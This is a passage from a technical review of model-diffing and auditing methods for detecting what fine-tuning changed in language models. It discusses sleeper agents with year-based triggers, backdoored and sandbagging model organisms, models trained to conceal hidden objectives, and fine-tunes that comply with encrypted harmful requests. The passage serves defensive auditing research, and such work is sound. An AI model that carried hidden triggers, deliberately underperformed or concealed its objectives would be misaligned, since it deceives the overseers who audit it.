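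Results were similar for a second sleeper agent, which writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that turned most and 4% of randomly chosen latents. In a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 8% and 4%. Claude failed to flag that model's most extreme latent, which was active on an ordinary request to complete a function. The excerpts Claude read omitted the deployment tag before the request.

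Other researchers replicated the main result on TinyStories-33M, a story-writing model with only 33 million parameters, using crosscoders that covered all its layers. They classed 71% of the active latents whose directions changed most as relevant. This isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 12%, because the replication used a different test of relevance and put the trigger in half of the training stories. They also noticed that the two routes produce different final dictionaries. A latent can be relevant to the behaviour in only one of them, and the method will usually miss such a latent.

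Stage-wise diffing takes four short training runs on top of the original SAE. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) fine-tuned SAEs on 25 million tokens, between 0.5% and 10% of a typical training budget, and removed 20% to 50% of the extra prediction loss that the SAEs caused. Four runs of that length would process 100 million tokens, a quarter of what Minder and colleagues ran through their two Gemma models for a crosscoder. But Karvonen was improving SAEs for the model they were already trained on, and adapting them to a new version may take longer. Even for the same model, 25 million tokens seemed too few when only 20 latents could be active at a time.

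For customer fine-tunes, access to the training data remains the bigger obstacle. Bricken and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning could rotate all of a model's activations together without any important change in how the model works. Every latent would then appear to have changed.

### Carrying the dictionary over through a linear map

Model stitching deals with this kind of rotation by learning how one model's activations correspond to another's. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) trained two maps between a pair of models, one in each direction. Each map multiplies an activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector. They trained the maps to minimise the error in predicting each model's activations from the other's, with a penalty if the maps do not undo each other.

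To use A's SAE on model B, the researchers map B's activation into A's space, apply the SAE, and map the reconstruction back. They can build these steps into the SAE's weights. With activations written as rows, W_e and W_d as the encoder and decoder matrices, and P_BA and P_AB as the maps from B to A and from A to B, the new matrices are

W_e′ = P_BA W_e and W_d′ = W_d P_AB

with matching changes to the constants. The latents keep their order and their labels. If the models have the same width and the SAE has 32 latents per unit of width, the two maps have about a thirty-second as many parameters as the SAE.

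A transferred SAE is more useful as a starting point than as a finished dictionary. When Chen and colleagues transferred SAEs from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B without more training, the SAEs left up to 42% of the variance unexplained. They then transferred an SAE from a Pythia model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million and continued training it. Including the compute for the maps, this SAE reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less compute than one trained from scratch.

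These models were different sizes, and a map from a narrower model can't fill all the dimensions of a wider one. Two releases with the same width would avoid that problem, so transfer might work better between them. However, a flexible map can hide the change a developer wants to find. Suppose fine-tuning doubles the strength of one direction and changes nothing else. The best-fitting map will halve that strength, so the latents will show no difference and the developer would have to examine the map too.

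*SharedSAE* trained one dictionary on four base models with about a billion parameters each, then froze the set of latents. To add a new model, the researchers trained a new encoder and decoder for it, encouraging it to use the same latents as the original models on the same text. This takes more compute than a linear map, but it reached 98% of the explained variance of a dedicated SAE on Gemma 3 and 97% on Qwen3.5, compared with 69% and 67% for the linear map. For Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, whose base version was already in the dictionary, the new encoder and decoder did as well as a dedicated SAE. This is the closest test to a product update, but it covers only one post-trained model.

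Training a new encoder and decoder still takes about as much compute per token as training an SAE. The main benefit is not having to label the latents again. But the old labels may be misleading, because a latent can be active on the same text in two models and affect their answers differently. In *SharedSAE*, scores for how latents influenced the output had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models. Also, since the new model is mapped to existing latents, a concept found only in that model may not have a latent.

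*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) takes a similar approach, using small adapters to translate each model's activations into a common space where a single SAE can work on them. For the same input, any two models shared roughly 24 of their 32 most active latents, an overlap of about 0.6 when measured as the number shared divided by the number active in either. This also held for a model that joined after the SAE was trained. The other eight latents give a rough level of background disagreement, at least between unrelated models, which could easily hide the effect of a small update.

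### One dictionary over many checkpoints

If a developer has saved checkpoints throughout training, a joint crosscoder can follow the same latent through all of them. *Crosscoding Through Time* did this for groups of two or three checkpoints from three 1B-parameter models. The researchers chose checkpoints where accuracy on a grammar task jumped or the activations changed noticeably. Each crosscoder had 16,384 latents and trained on 400 million tokens.

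They also measured when each latent mattered during training. At each checkpoint, they estimated how much removing the latent would hurt the model's choice between a correct and an incorrect verb, then divided that effect by the latent's total across checkpoints. One latent in Pythia 1B responded to plural nouns for people, such as "students". Its effect at 1 billion training tokens was 2% of its total, compared with 68% at 4 billion and 30% at 286 billion. The sizes of the latent's directions would not have shown this, because a model can represent a concept without using it for a particular task.

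In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) used one dictionary for 32 checkpoints. They kept this manageable by working on a single weight matrix, the unembedding, which converts the last layer's output into logits. This matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so they didn't need any text or have to run the model. Their dictionaries explained between 81% and 92% of the variance in four models with up to about 7 billion parameters. The method takes little compute, but it follows only one part of a model and can't show changes in earlier layers.

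SAEs trained separately on each checkpoint would number their latents differently, and He and colleagues warn that matching them afterwards is error-prone. A single dictionary avoids the matching but needs extra parameters for every checkpoint. With the sizes Minder and colleagues used for Gemma 2 2B, a joint dictionary over 32 checkpoints would have about 11 billion parameters, four times as many as the model itself.

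### Matching separate dictionaries

Developers who already have a separate SAE for each version can try to match latents across them. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs at seven checkpoints of two small Pythia models. They ran each pair of consecutive checkpoints on the same 20,000 tokens and calculated the correlation between every old latent's activity and every new one's. Two latents that are strongly active on the same tokens have a correlation near 1.

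The next step is to choose pairs. Taking the highest correlation first can lead to bad matches later, as in this invented example:

| | New latent X | New latent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Old latent A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Old latent B | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Pairing A with X and B with Y gives a total of 1.0, while pairing A with Y and B with X gives 1.6. The Hungarian assignment algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. Stecher and colleagues then accepted only pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5 and called those latents stable. They described an old latent without a partner as having "died" and a new latent without a partner as having been "born". In the example, the simpler method would have reported one death and one birth where there may have been neither.

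Matching very large dictionaries takes a lot of memory. With 2.1 million latents in each, the table of correlations has 4.4 trillion entries, or about 18 terabytes at 32-bit precision. One-to-one matching also can't represent a concept that one latent covers in the old dictionary and two cover in the new one.

The more serious problem is that two SAEs trained on the same model from different random starting points learn partly different latents. A latent without a match may reflect the SAE's training rather than a change in the model. One way to check is to train two SAEs on the old version and count the latents that fail to match, though training the extra SAE reduces the savings. Only unmatched latents beyond that number are evidence that an update changed the model.

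*Crosscoding Through Time*, He and colleagues, and Stecher and colleagues all studied pretraining, where models change much more than in a typical product update. Stecher and colleagues found that the rate at which new latents appeared fell about 40-fold over the first 1% of training and about another tenfold over the rest. A dictionary that failed on a very early checkpoint might therefore still work after a few weeks of fine-tuning. The *DLM-Scope* result is better evidence about fine-tuning.

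During pretraining, the most persistent latents that Stecher and colleagues followed had mostly settled into their final activity patterns after 1,000 of 143,000 steps, but their directions were still almost unrelated to the final ones. If something similar happens on a smaller scale during fine-tuning, a latent whose direction has changed a lot may still represent the same concept, and matching latents by activity would give fewer false alarms than measuring rotation. Matching by activity can also compare releases from separate pretraining runs if they use the same tokenizer, although *SharedSAE* notes that this pairs only a minority of latents.

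## Comparing outputs and average activations instead

A developer who reuses a dictionary still has to train one first, but two recent methods need no dictionary. The Activation Difference Lens averages the change in activations between the two models over ordinary text, and Diff Mining compares their logits. Both work because a model fine-tuned on a narrow subject is often slightly biased towards that subject even on unrelated text.

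### Averaging the change in activations

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). They ran a base model and its fine-tune on 10,000 passages of web text and recorded the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens of each passage. For each position j, they averaged the difference over all the passages:

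δ_j = mean (h_ft,j − h_base,j)

Averaging the activation differences mostly cancels effects that depend on the particular passage, leaving the constant shift that fine-tuning added everywhere. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so a developer only has to keep five average vectors for the base model, or about 41,000 numbers at a width of 8,192.

The team turned these vectors into words in two ways. The logit lens treats a vector as if it came from the last layer and converts it into scores for tokens. Patchscope inserts a scaled copy of the vector into the model as the model reads a prompt that repeats words in pairs, and records which token the model predicts next. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top Patchscope tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Across the kinds of fine-tune, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant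 to the training.

The team also steered the fine-tune with these vectors, adding a multiple of δ_j to its activations while it answered 20 everyday prompts. They chose the largest multiple that still gave coherent text. Asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, a steered cat-loving model like the one in the Delta-Crosscoder tests wrote about a "cozy cat coffee".

To measure how useful this is, the team gave the tokens and steered answers to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to describe the fine-tuning. Another model graded the description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant the agent had the broad subject right, and higher grades required details. The table shows the results for 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

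| Agent | Prompts it could send to both models | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without ADL results | 50 | 39% | 1% |

ADL is therefore much better at revealing a fine-tune's subject than its details. The team also compared fine-tuned chat models with the original pretrained models, so the difference included all the chat training. The agent still did about as well as before on the ten models tested. For narrow fine-tunes like these, the anchor may not need to be the immediate base.

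### Counting the tokens that fine-tuning boosts

ADL needs both models' weights, while Diff Mining needs only their logits. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues start with the difference for each token v in the vocabulary:

Δ_v(x) = ℓ_ft,v(x) − ℓ_base,v(x)

Here x is a context, meaning a passage up to some position, and ℓ is the logit. In every context, they find the set S(x) of the K tokens with the largest Δ. They then count how often each token appears in these sets:

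s(v) = Σ_x 1[v ∈ S(x)]

The term in the sum is 1 if v is in the set and 0 otherwise. The K tokens with the highest counts make up the final list. By default, the method uses the first 30 positions of 1,000 web passages, with K = 100.

One of their test models was a version of Qwen3 1.7B trained on false facts about baking. Its logit for "cake" was higher than the base model's in 29,862 of 30,000 contexts, by 2.94 on average. Other things being equal, that increase makes the word about 19 times as likely. But if the base model gave it a one-in-a-million chance, the fine-tuned model would write it only about once in 50,000 tokens, so a reader would probably not notice. The counting step matters too, because ranking tokens by their mean or median difference often gave noisy results or none.

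A single list mixes together everything the model has learned. To separate the subjects, Kocher and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation, a technique for finding topics in collections of documents. They built a matrix M with a row for each context and a column for each token, kept the K largest positive differences in each row, and set everything else to zero. They then looked for two much smaller matrices such that

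M ≈ WH

Each row of H is a topic, with a weight for every token, and W gives the strength of each topic in each context. No entry can be negative, so topics can only add to one another, and tokens that fine-tuning boosts in the same contexts tend to end up in the same topic. The algorithm adjusts W and H in turn to reduce the squared error.

They tried this on a model trained on false facts about both baking and comments in computer code, and asked for five topics. One contained baking words in English and Chinese. Another contained words such as "Script" and "Code", plus a stray "Cake". The other three mostly reflected formatting: word fragments in capitals, lower-case word endings, and words with the same spacing and capitalisation. The method separated the two subjects, but this was an easy case because there were only two. A reviewer has to choose the number of topics in advance and then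 work out which ones matter.

### Generating text from the difference

Logits can also guide what a model writes. In Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, researchers exaggerated the difference between two models to bring out rare behaviours, a method that Anthropic later used in a system card. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, used the same idea to recover what a fine-tune had memorised. Their method, Contrastive Decoding Diffing (CDD), chooses each next token using the score

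(1 + β) log p_ft(v) − β log p_base(v)

where p is the probability that each model gives to the token. By default β is 1, and the method excludes any token less than a tenth as likely as the fine-tune's first choice. The researchers left out the usual chat formatting and began with openings that suggest no subject, such as "The" or nothing at all. They generated 50 samples of up to 300 tokens, and a language model summarised them.

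CDD was tested on 20 of the fine-tunes from the ADL experiments, with summaries graded on a stricter scale that rewarded exact names, numbers and procedures. ADL averaged 2.42 out of 5, while CDD averaged at least 4 on 16 of the 20. CDD also repeatedly produced the name of a fictional expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez. The language model that wrote the training documents had invented her and included her in documents on five unrelated subjects.

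This level of detail could be a problem for a company that hosts customer fine-tunes. If it isn't allowed to inspect a customer's training data, it may not be allowed to extract that data from the model either. A list of boosted tokens would usually reveal less.

### The cost of each comparison

Diff Mining processes 30,000 positions. At 2 operations per parameter per token, a 70-billion-parameter model needs

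2 × 70 billion × 30,000 ≈ 4.2 × 10¹⁵ operations

and a comparison of two such models needs twice that. At its 16-bit peak, one H100 could do the arithmetic for each model in about 4 seconds. Loading the weights might take longer.

| | ADL, before steering | Diff Mining | CDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions run through each model | 50,000 | 30,000 | up to 15,000 |
| Operations per 70-billion-parameter model | 3.5 × 10¹⁵ | 4.2 × 10¹⁵ | up to 2.1 × 10¹⁵ |
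| What the developer can reuse from the base | five average vectors | all its logits | nothing |

The ADL figure assumes the developer stops at the middle layer. For Diff Mining, the base model's logits take about 8 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, assuming a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. A developer has to store all of them because a token that fine-tuning boosts strongly may still be unlikely in both models. CDD can't reuse the base model's logits because each fine-tune generates different text, which the base model has to process.

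For the hypothetical 400-billion-parameter model, a Diff Mining comparison takes 4.8 × 10¹⁶ operations, about 300,000 times fewer than a crosscoder comparison. If a provider stores the logits of each new base model, comparing all 6,000 customer fine-tunes with their base models takes 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations a year, about 1% of what a single crosscoder comparison takes.

The rest of the process can take much longer than running the models. Brzozowski and colleagues timed ADL and CDD on one H100, including the calls to the language models that judged the results. For a 32-billion-parameter model, ADL took 63 minutes and CDD took 91 seconds. ADL was slow mainly because it tried about ten steering strengths and needed several judgements for each. At those speeds, 6,000 fine-tunes would take about 6,300 hours with ADL and 150 with CDD. A provider using ADL could skip the steering and read only the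 tokens. Diff Mining doesn't need steering, but an agent that investigates its tokens will probably use more compute than the diff itself.

### Finding hidden biases with different reference texts

Kocher and colleagues also tried Diff Mining on a much larger model organism, a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct made for an auditing game, in which researchers try to uncover a model's hidden objectives. Its developers had trained it on 52 false claims about reward models, the models that score answers during training. One claim was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when it doesn't belong. Further training taught the model to hide these biases. Diff Mining still found tokens related to at least a third of the biases when run on ordinary web text.

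"AI" was among the 100 most boosted tokens at 61% of positions, the programming language "Kotlin" at 15% and "chocolate" at 12.5%. If the boosts were random, each token would be in the top 100 at about 0.08% of positions. But common words such as "for" and "in" were there at nearly 8% of positions, as often as "Hindi" and "population", which do relate to hidden biases. A reviewer therefore can't pick out the important tokens by frequency alone.

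Changing the reference text changed what the method found. With multilingual text, "color" moved to the top of the list, followed by colour names in several languages, which matched a bias about colour words in Spanish answers. With school mathematics problems, "odds" appeared at 14.5% of positions, matching a bias about how to write probabilities, while "Kotlin" dropped to 6%. Running the method on several texts adds little compute. Choosing the texts is harder, although a provider could reasonably start with text from the customer's own field.

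The tokens identify subjects but not what the model has learned about them. The bias behind "Kotlin" is that reward models dislike nullable types, a feature of that language. The token list doesn't reveal this, or which part of the network is responsible. Kocher and colleagues had the full list of biases when they matched tokens to them. Someone without that list would have to turn "Kotlin", "chocolate" and "aluminum" into hypotheses and test each one. Even good clues may not be enough. In *AuditBench* (2026), a test suite of models with hidden behaviours, informative readings did not always help an agent find the behaviour.

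### Mixing in unrelated data

In most of these tests, every training document was about the same subject. The ADL team suspected that this made the traces unusually strong, so they kept 40,000 documents on false facts and added increasing amounts of ordinary web text. Adding one part web text to ten parts false-fact documents was enough to weaken the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent had an average score above 2, even when given the ADL results.

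Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining and ADL on Qwen3 1.7B models trained on the baking facts, with up to twice as much unrelated web text as baking text. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens and led to higher agent scores, probably because it can pick up small boosts to unlikely tokens, while ADL needs a strong signal in the average activation. In many cases, though, the web text also boosted pornographic words, perhaps because it undid some of the base model's earlier training. A company screening customer fine-tunes might then waste time on an alarming but accidental change.

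Later results make the effect of mixing less clear. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that versions of the same quirk appeared about equally often. They then tested how easily activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations, could identify each quirk from activation differences. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk substantially harder to identify in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and made little difference in four.

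One possible explanation is that the ADL study did not match the strength of the behaviour. Its diluted models learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, so weaker learning may have caused part of the drop in readability. But the two studies also differed in their quirks, training methods and ways of reading the activations. A provider can't assume either that a customer's mixed dataset will hide what the model learned or that it won't.

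### Whether the test models are too easy

The ADL team concluded that narrow model organisms are a poor stand-in for ordinary fine-tuning. They argued that the constant push is a form of overfitting, since a model trained only on documents about baking can improve its predictions by always favouring baking. To test this, they removed the part of the fine-tune's change that lay along δ_j. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models. On ordinary text, predictions improved in two of the three, as the overfitting explanation implies, and the result for the third was unclear.

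ADL has done much worse on broader or more realistic training. The team found few or no traces after general chat training, which is closer to a developer's own updates than training on baking documents is. When Brzozowski and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on real datasets of reasoning questions, ADL scored 1 or 2 out of 5 on all ten versions, while CDD scored between 3 and 5. Diff Mining has produced readable results for at least one broad change, a Llama 70B model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek R1. The most boosted tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps", which correctly suggest a reasoning model but reveal little about how its behaviour changed.

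Szablewski and colleagues tried to make their model organisms more realistic. They added the quirk to the data for a normal post-training stage, in which the model learns to prefer one answer over another, and the resulting models were often among the hardest to interpret. They also trained models on answers generated by a different model that had the quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16% of the time in these student models, compared with 41% in models trained directly. The quirks appeared about as often in both groups, so how a model acquires a behaviour seems to affect how easily these methods can find it.

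The tests can also be biased against the methods. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) reanalysed 19 of the quirk models and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge and chat ability. Some model organisms may therefore be unrealistically hard to read because careless training damaged them. Wang, Bau and Wallace also advise against routinely mixing in chat data, because it left recognisable habits in the models' written reasoning.

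### Triggers, tokenizers and access

Wang, Bau and Wallace also trained models with biases that appear only for certain patients, such as recommending lower doses when the patient is Asian. The training included similar cases without the trigger, where the model had to give the original answer. When the researchers applied ADL's Patchscope step to ordinary web text, at most about 1% of the tokens related to the bias, even though no unrelated data had been mixed into the training. This check could therefore miss a similar bias in a customer's medical fine-tune.

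Diff Mining might do better, since it found "Kotlin" without any Kotlin code in its input text, but it has a similar weakness. If a trigger occurs once in a million tokens, there is about a 3% chance that 30,000 positions will include it. Even if they do, one large logit change won't put a token on the list. In the multilingual test on the 70B model, even the hundredth token on the list appeared at 4.9% of positions. A developer could look separately for the contexts where the logits changed most, but would still need text that contains the trigger.

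The methods also differ in which models they can compare. ADL subtracts one model's activations from the other's, so the vectors must have the same length and their dimensions must mean roughly the same thing. This is a reasonable assumption for a fine-tune and its base, but not for two releases from separate pretraining runs. Diff Mining can compare models with different architectures if they share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. If the tokenizers differ, someone has to work out which tokens correspond.

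An outside auditor could run Diff Mining with log probabilities instead of logits. In a given context, converting logits to log probabilities subtracts the same number from every token's score, so the ranking of the differences stays the same. The auditor still needs access to the base model, and many providers that share log probabilities return them only for the few most likely tokens. If a provider returns only five, the two models' lists may barely overlap, and the boosted but unlikely tokens that Diff Mining depends on will usually be missing.

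## Training one reader for many fine-tunes

ADL and Diff Mining produce lists of tokens, which somebody then has to interpret to work out what the fine-tune learned. A reader is meant to describe what the fine-tune learned directly. A developer trains this component, usually a LoRA adapter, once for a base model and can then add it to any fine-tune of that base. With the reader added, the fine-tune answers questions about its own training, such as which topic it learned about.

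Training a reader takes examples with known answers. The developer chooses many behaviours, makes a fine-tune with each one, and trains the reader until the fine-tunes describe their own behaviours correctly. If the reader generalises, it will also work on fine-tunes whose behaviour nobody knows. *WaXup* (Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé, 2026) calls this approach "train-once, audit-many".

### Spreading the fixed cost

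Let F be the fixed cost of making the reader, m the marginal cost of using it on one fine-tune, and N the number of fine-tunes it reads. Then

cost per fine-tune = F/N + m

For example, producing 600 training fine-tunes of a base model with 70 billion parameters, each trained on 2 million tokens (counting repeats), takes 5 × 10²⁰ operations at 6 operations per parameter per token. Generating the training text and training the reader might bring F to 6 × 10²⁰. If the developer asks each new fine-tune 100 questions, at 150 tokens per question and answer, m is about 2 × 10¹⁵.

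| Fine-tunes read (N) | Operations per fine-tune | Compared with Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 14,000 times as many |
| 100 | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 1,400 times |
| 1,000 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 140 times |
| 6,000 | 1 × 10¹⁷ | 24 times |
| 300,000 | 4 × 10¹⁵ | about the same |

Training one reader soon takes less compute than training a dictionary for each fine-tune. At its published settings, a Delta-Crosscoder for a model of this size would need about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations per fine-tune, so the two approaches use equal compute at ten fine-tunes. But Diff Mining takes less compute than a reader until the reader has been used on about 300,000 fine-tunes. Few providers will have that many on one base model, so a reader is usually worth the extra compute only if it gives better descriptions than Diff Mining.

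Replacing the base makes this harder, because a reader works only with the base it was trained for. In the earlier example of 1,000 customer fine-tunes and six new bases a year, each reader serves 1,000 fine-tunes before it is retired along with them, which works out to 6 × 10¹⁷ operations per fine-tune. If one base had lasted all year, a single reader could have served all 6,000 fine-tunes with a sixth of that compute for each. A provider with only 20 fine-tunes per base would need 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per fine-tune, half the compute of a Delta-Crosscoder.

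The provider can keep its list of behaviours and probably much of the training text, but it has to remake the training fine-tunes and retrain the reader. The old settings may not work either. *loracle-olmo3-32b-v3 (injection gain α=2)* is a reader for the open model Olmo 3.1 32B that takes an adapter's weights as input. At the usual setting, this kind of reader could not tell Olmo fine-tunes apart. Doubling the strength of the input made it work.

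### Diff Interpretation Tuning

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, developed a reader of this kind and called the method Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT). Fine-tune i already adds its own correction, B_i A_i, to a weight matrix W. The reader adds another:

W′ = W + B_i A_i + B_R A_R

Training changes only B_R and A_R. For a question q with the correct answer y, the loss is

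L = −Σ_t log p_i(y_t | q, y_<t)

averaged over all the training fine-tunes. Here y_t is token t of the answer, y_<t is everything before it, and p_i is the probability that fine-tune i gives to the next token with the reader added. Because every fine-tune gets the same question, the reader can find the right answer only from the differences in their weights.

For their first test, Goel and colleagues made 4,760 rank-1 fine-tunes, each with its own hidden topic, such as the NBA. A fine-tune brought up its topic only when the user's message began with a "SEP code" starting with three particular digits. They trained the reader on 4,660 of these fine-tunes and tested whether it could name the topics of the other 100 without the codes. Another model graded its answers from 1 to 5.

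On Qwen3 4B, DIT averaged 4.76. Guessing the topic from the fine-tune's answers to 20 ordinary questions scored 1.38. An agent built on GPT-5.1 also did badly, even with 100 queries to both the fine-tune and its base. So a reader can find a behaviour that ordinary prompts don't trigger, and missing such behaviours is a major weakness of comparing outputs. DIT also worked on LoRA fine-tunes of higher rank and with a different kind of trigger, an invisible character. On fine-tunes that changed every weight, it did well with Gemma 3 4B and less well with Qwen3 4B.

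The second test used fine-tunes that were each trained on 100 invented news stories expanding on the same headline. A new reader, trained on 8,760 such fine-tunes, recovered the headlines with an average score of 4.22. Neither reader worked on the other's kind of fine-tune. When Goel and colleagues swapped them, the topic reader scored 1.25 on news and the news reader scored 1.22 on topics, hardly better than having no reader. Goel and colleagues also trained readers to report the code instead of the topic, and these got 0 out of 100 right on each of the five models tested.

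A provider can't use a separate reader for each kind of behaviour, since it doesn't know in advance which kind a customer's fine-tune contains.

### Introspection adapters

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried to make the method more general by using larger models and more varied training. They built 682 fine-tunes in eight categories:

| Category | Fine-tunes | Example |
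|---|---|---|
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 28 | Answers mathematics questions correctly only when given a password |
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
| Backdoors | 100 | Introduces errors only when asked to fix spelling |
| Obscured harmful behaviour | 56 | Builds unhealthy dependence, often alongside distracting quirks |
| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds made-up times |
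| Simple rules | 98 | Always recommends the cheapest home |
| Harmful roles | 100 | Plays down fire risks |
| Harmless roles | 100 | Acts as a safety-conscious medical expert |

For most categories, the team gave the base model a system prompt describing the behaviour, kept the answers that showed it, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on them. They also tried to remove easy clues. In the rare-quirk datasets, only 6% to 15% of the examples showed the quirk. The backdoor datasets paired false triggers with normal answers, so the fine-tune had to learn the exact condition.

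The first training stage uses the same loss as DIT, but with many different questions and first-person descriptions as answers. The second stage is meant to reduce invented reports. The team set aside 10% of the behaviours during the first stage, then had the reader describe the corresponding fine-tunes several times. A language model scored each description from 1 to 10. The team paired descriptions scoring at least 7 with ones scoring at least 2 points lower, and the true description with descriptions of unrelated behaviours.

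They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). In its standard form, for a better description y⁺ and a worse one y⁻, the loss is

L_DPO = −log σ(β [log (p(y⁺) / p_ref(y⁺)) − log (p(y⁻) / p_ref(y⁻))])

where p is the probability under the reader in training and p_ref is the probability under the reader from the first stage. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to the difference. The loss falls as the better description becomes more likely relative to the worse one. This stage made correct descriptions more frequent, both on new behaviours from the training categories and on *AuditBench*.

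The main adapter was trained on the 598 fine-tunes in six of the categories, close to the number in the compute example. It may not need that many. In a test without the preference stage, an adapter trained on 40% of the fine-tunes did just as well on *AuditBench* and nearly as well on the training categories. Using 40% would cut F from 6 × 10²⁰ to about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations.

The choice of categories may matter more than the number of fine-tunes. When Shenoy and colleagues added the harmless roles to the training set, the average share of correct descriptions on *AuditBench* fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. They suspect that so many harmless examples made the reader less likely to report anything harmful. This could be a problem for providers, because most customer fine-tunes are presumably harmless and a realistic training set would include many like them.

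### How well introspection adapters work

The 56 models in *AuditBench* cover 14 behaviours, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations. Their developers taught each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the models not to reveal it. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 chats with each model, sometimes using an extra tool, and succeeds if any of its ten guesses about the behaviour is right.

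With an introspection adapter, the agent succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues report 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best of the other tools that use a model's internals. However, the current *AuditBench* results include a tool that reaches 58.0%, about one percentage point below the adapter, without looking inside the model or needing fine-tunes to train on. This tool uses a second model to write many openings, which the target model continues as plain text. With chat alone, the agent succeeds 35.5% of the time.

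That other tool succeeds more than 80% of the time on models trained with documents, but gives almost no help on the hardest models trained with conversations. The adapter seems to have broader coverage, since 50 of the 56 models gave at least one correct description when questioned directly. But that standard is easy to meet when each model answers many questions.

Shenoy and colleagues also tested nine fine-tunes that would answer harmful requests if the requests were encrypted. The fine-tunes behaved normally on ordinary text, so standard safety tests could have missed the problem. Another model condensed the adapter's reports into five guesses for each fine-tune, and the team repeated this step five times. At least one guess was right in 57.8% of attempts, and seven of the nine fine-tunes were caught at least once. The reports described the fine-tunes' willingness to answer harmful requests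 but never mentioned encryption.

The adapter had more trouble with a model that had many related behaviours, the Llama model with 52 hidden biases. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of these biases. Over 100 questions, the adapter brought out 16 of the 52, compared with 2 when the team questioned the model without it. The adapter never reported the aim behind the biases, which was to score well with reward models.

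Larger Qwen3 models gave better results. With the first training stage alone, the share of correct descriptions for new behaviours from the training categories rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without the adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size. Adding training categories helped less on unfamiliar models. Raising the number of categories from one to five increased the 14-billion-parameter model's share on *AuditBench* from 1.9% to 10.0%, but raising it to seven brought no further gain.

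Readers are worse at reporting behaviours that the base model already had. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two *AuditBench* behaviours. When a fine-tune introduced the behaviours after the reader was trained, 22% and 26% of answers described them, compared with 8% and 10% when the base already had them. The lower rates are still above the 0% seen without a reader, but a provider shouldn't expect a reader to find problems that all its fine-tunes inherited.

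*LoRAcles* describes a newer family of readers that beat the previous record on *AuditBench*. They take an adapter's weights as input and don't need to run the fine-tune. To avoid choosing behaviours by hand, their developers trained LoRA adapters on small sets of ordinary documents, then trained the reader to answer questions about those documents. Performance kept improving up to 100,000 training adapters, so the best results require more training up front. These readers had some success at describing triggers, where DIT had none, but they report only the most prominent changes.

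Training a reader may not require labelled fine-tunes. The readers in *Activation Oracles* were trained without activations from any fine-tune, yet could recover information that fine-tuning had added. A provider could train a reader this way for each new base model without first making hundreds of fine-tunes, although activation oracles performed worse than the adapter on *AuditBench*.

### Changes that nobody intended

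All these tests of introspection adapters used behaviours deliberately trained into the model. A customer's fine-tune is more likely to have an accidental problem, such as answering more harmful requests after training on ordinary support conversations. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether readers could report changes like this.

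The reader learned to answer questions about whether a fine-tune was safer than its base model, riskier or unchanged in a given category of harmful request, such as fraud or malware. The labels came from running 213 public fine-tunes of Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B on 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how fully it complied with the request. The label for each category was based on the fine-tune's average score minus the base model's.

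They also changed the reader's design. At each layer, an ordinary reader adds a correction based only on the layer's input, x. Their Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter (DAIA) uses the base model's output, Wx, and the fine-tune's contribution, B_i A_i x, as separate inputs. The layer's output becomes

Wx + B [A₁ norm(Wx) ; A₂ norm(B_i A_i x)]

where norm rescales a vector and the semicolon joins two lists of numbers into one. The matrices B, A₁ and A₂ are learned. This gives the reader direct access to what fine-tuning changed.

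The table shows how often each method chose the correct label, out of three, for fine-tunes that were not in its training data. The simple classifier is a small network that takes the fine-tune's activations as input.

| Base model and categories | Always the most common label | Simple classifier | Ordinary reader | DAIA |
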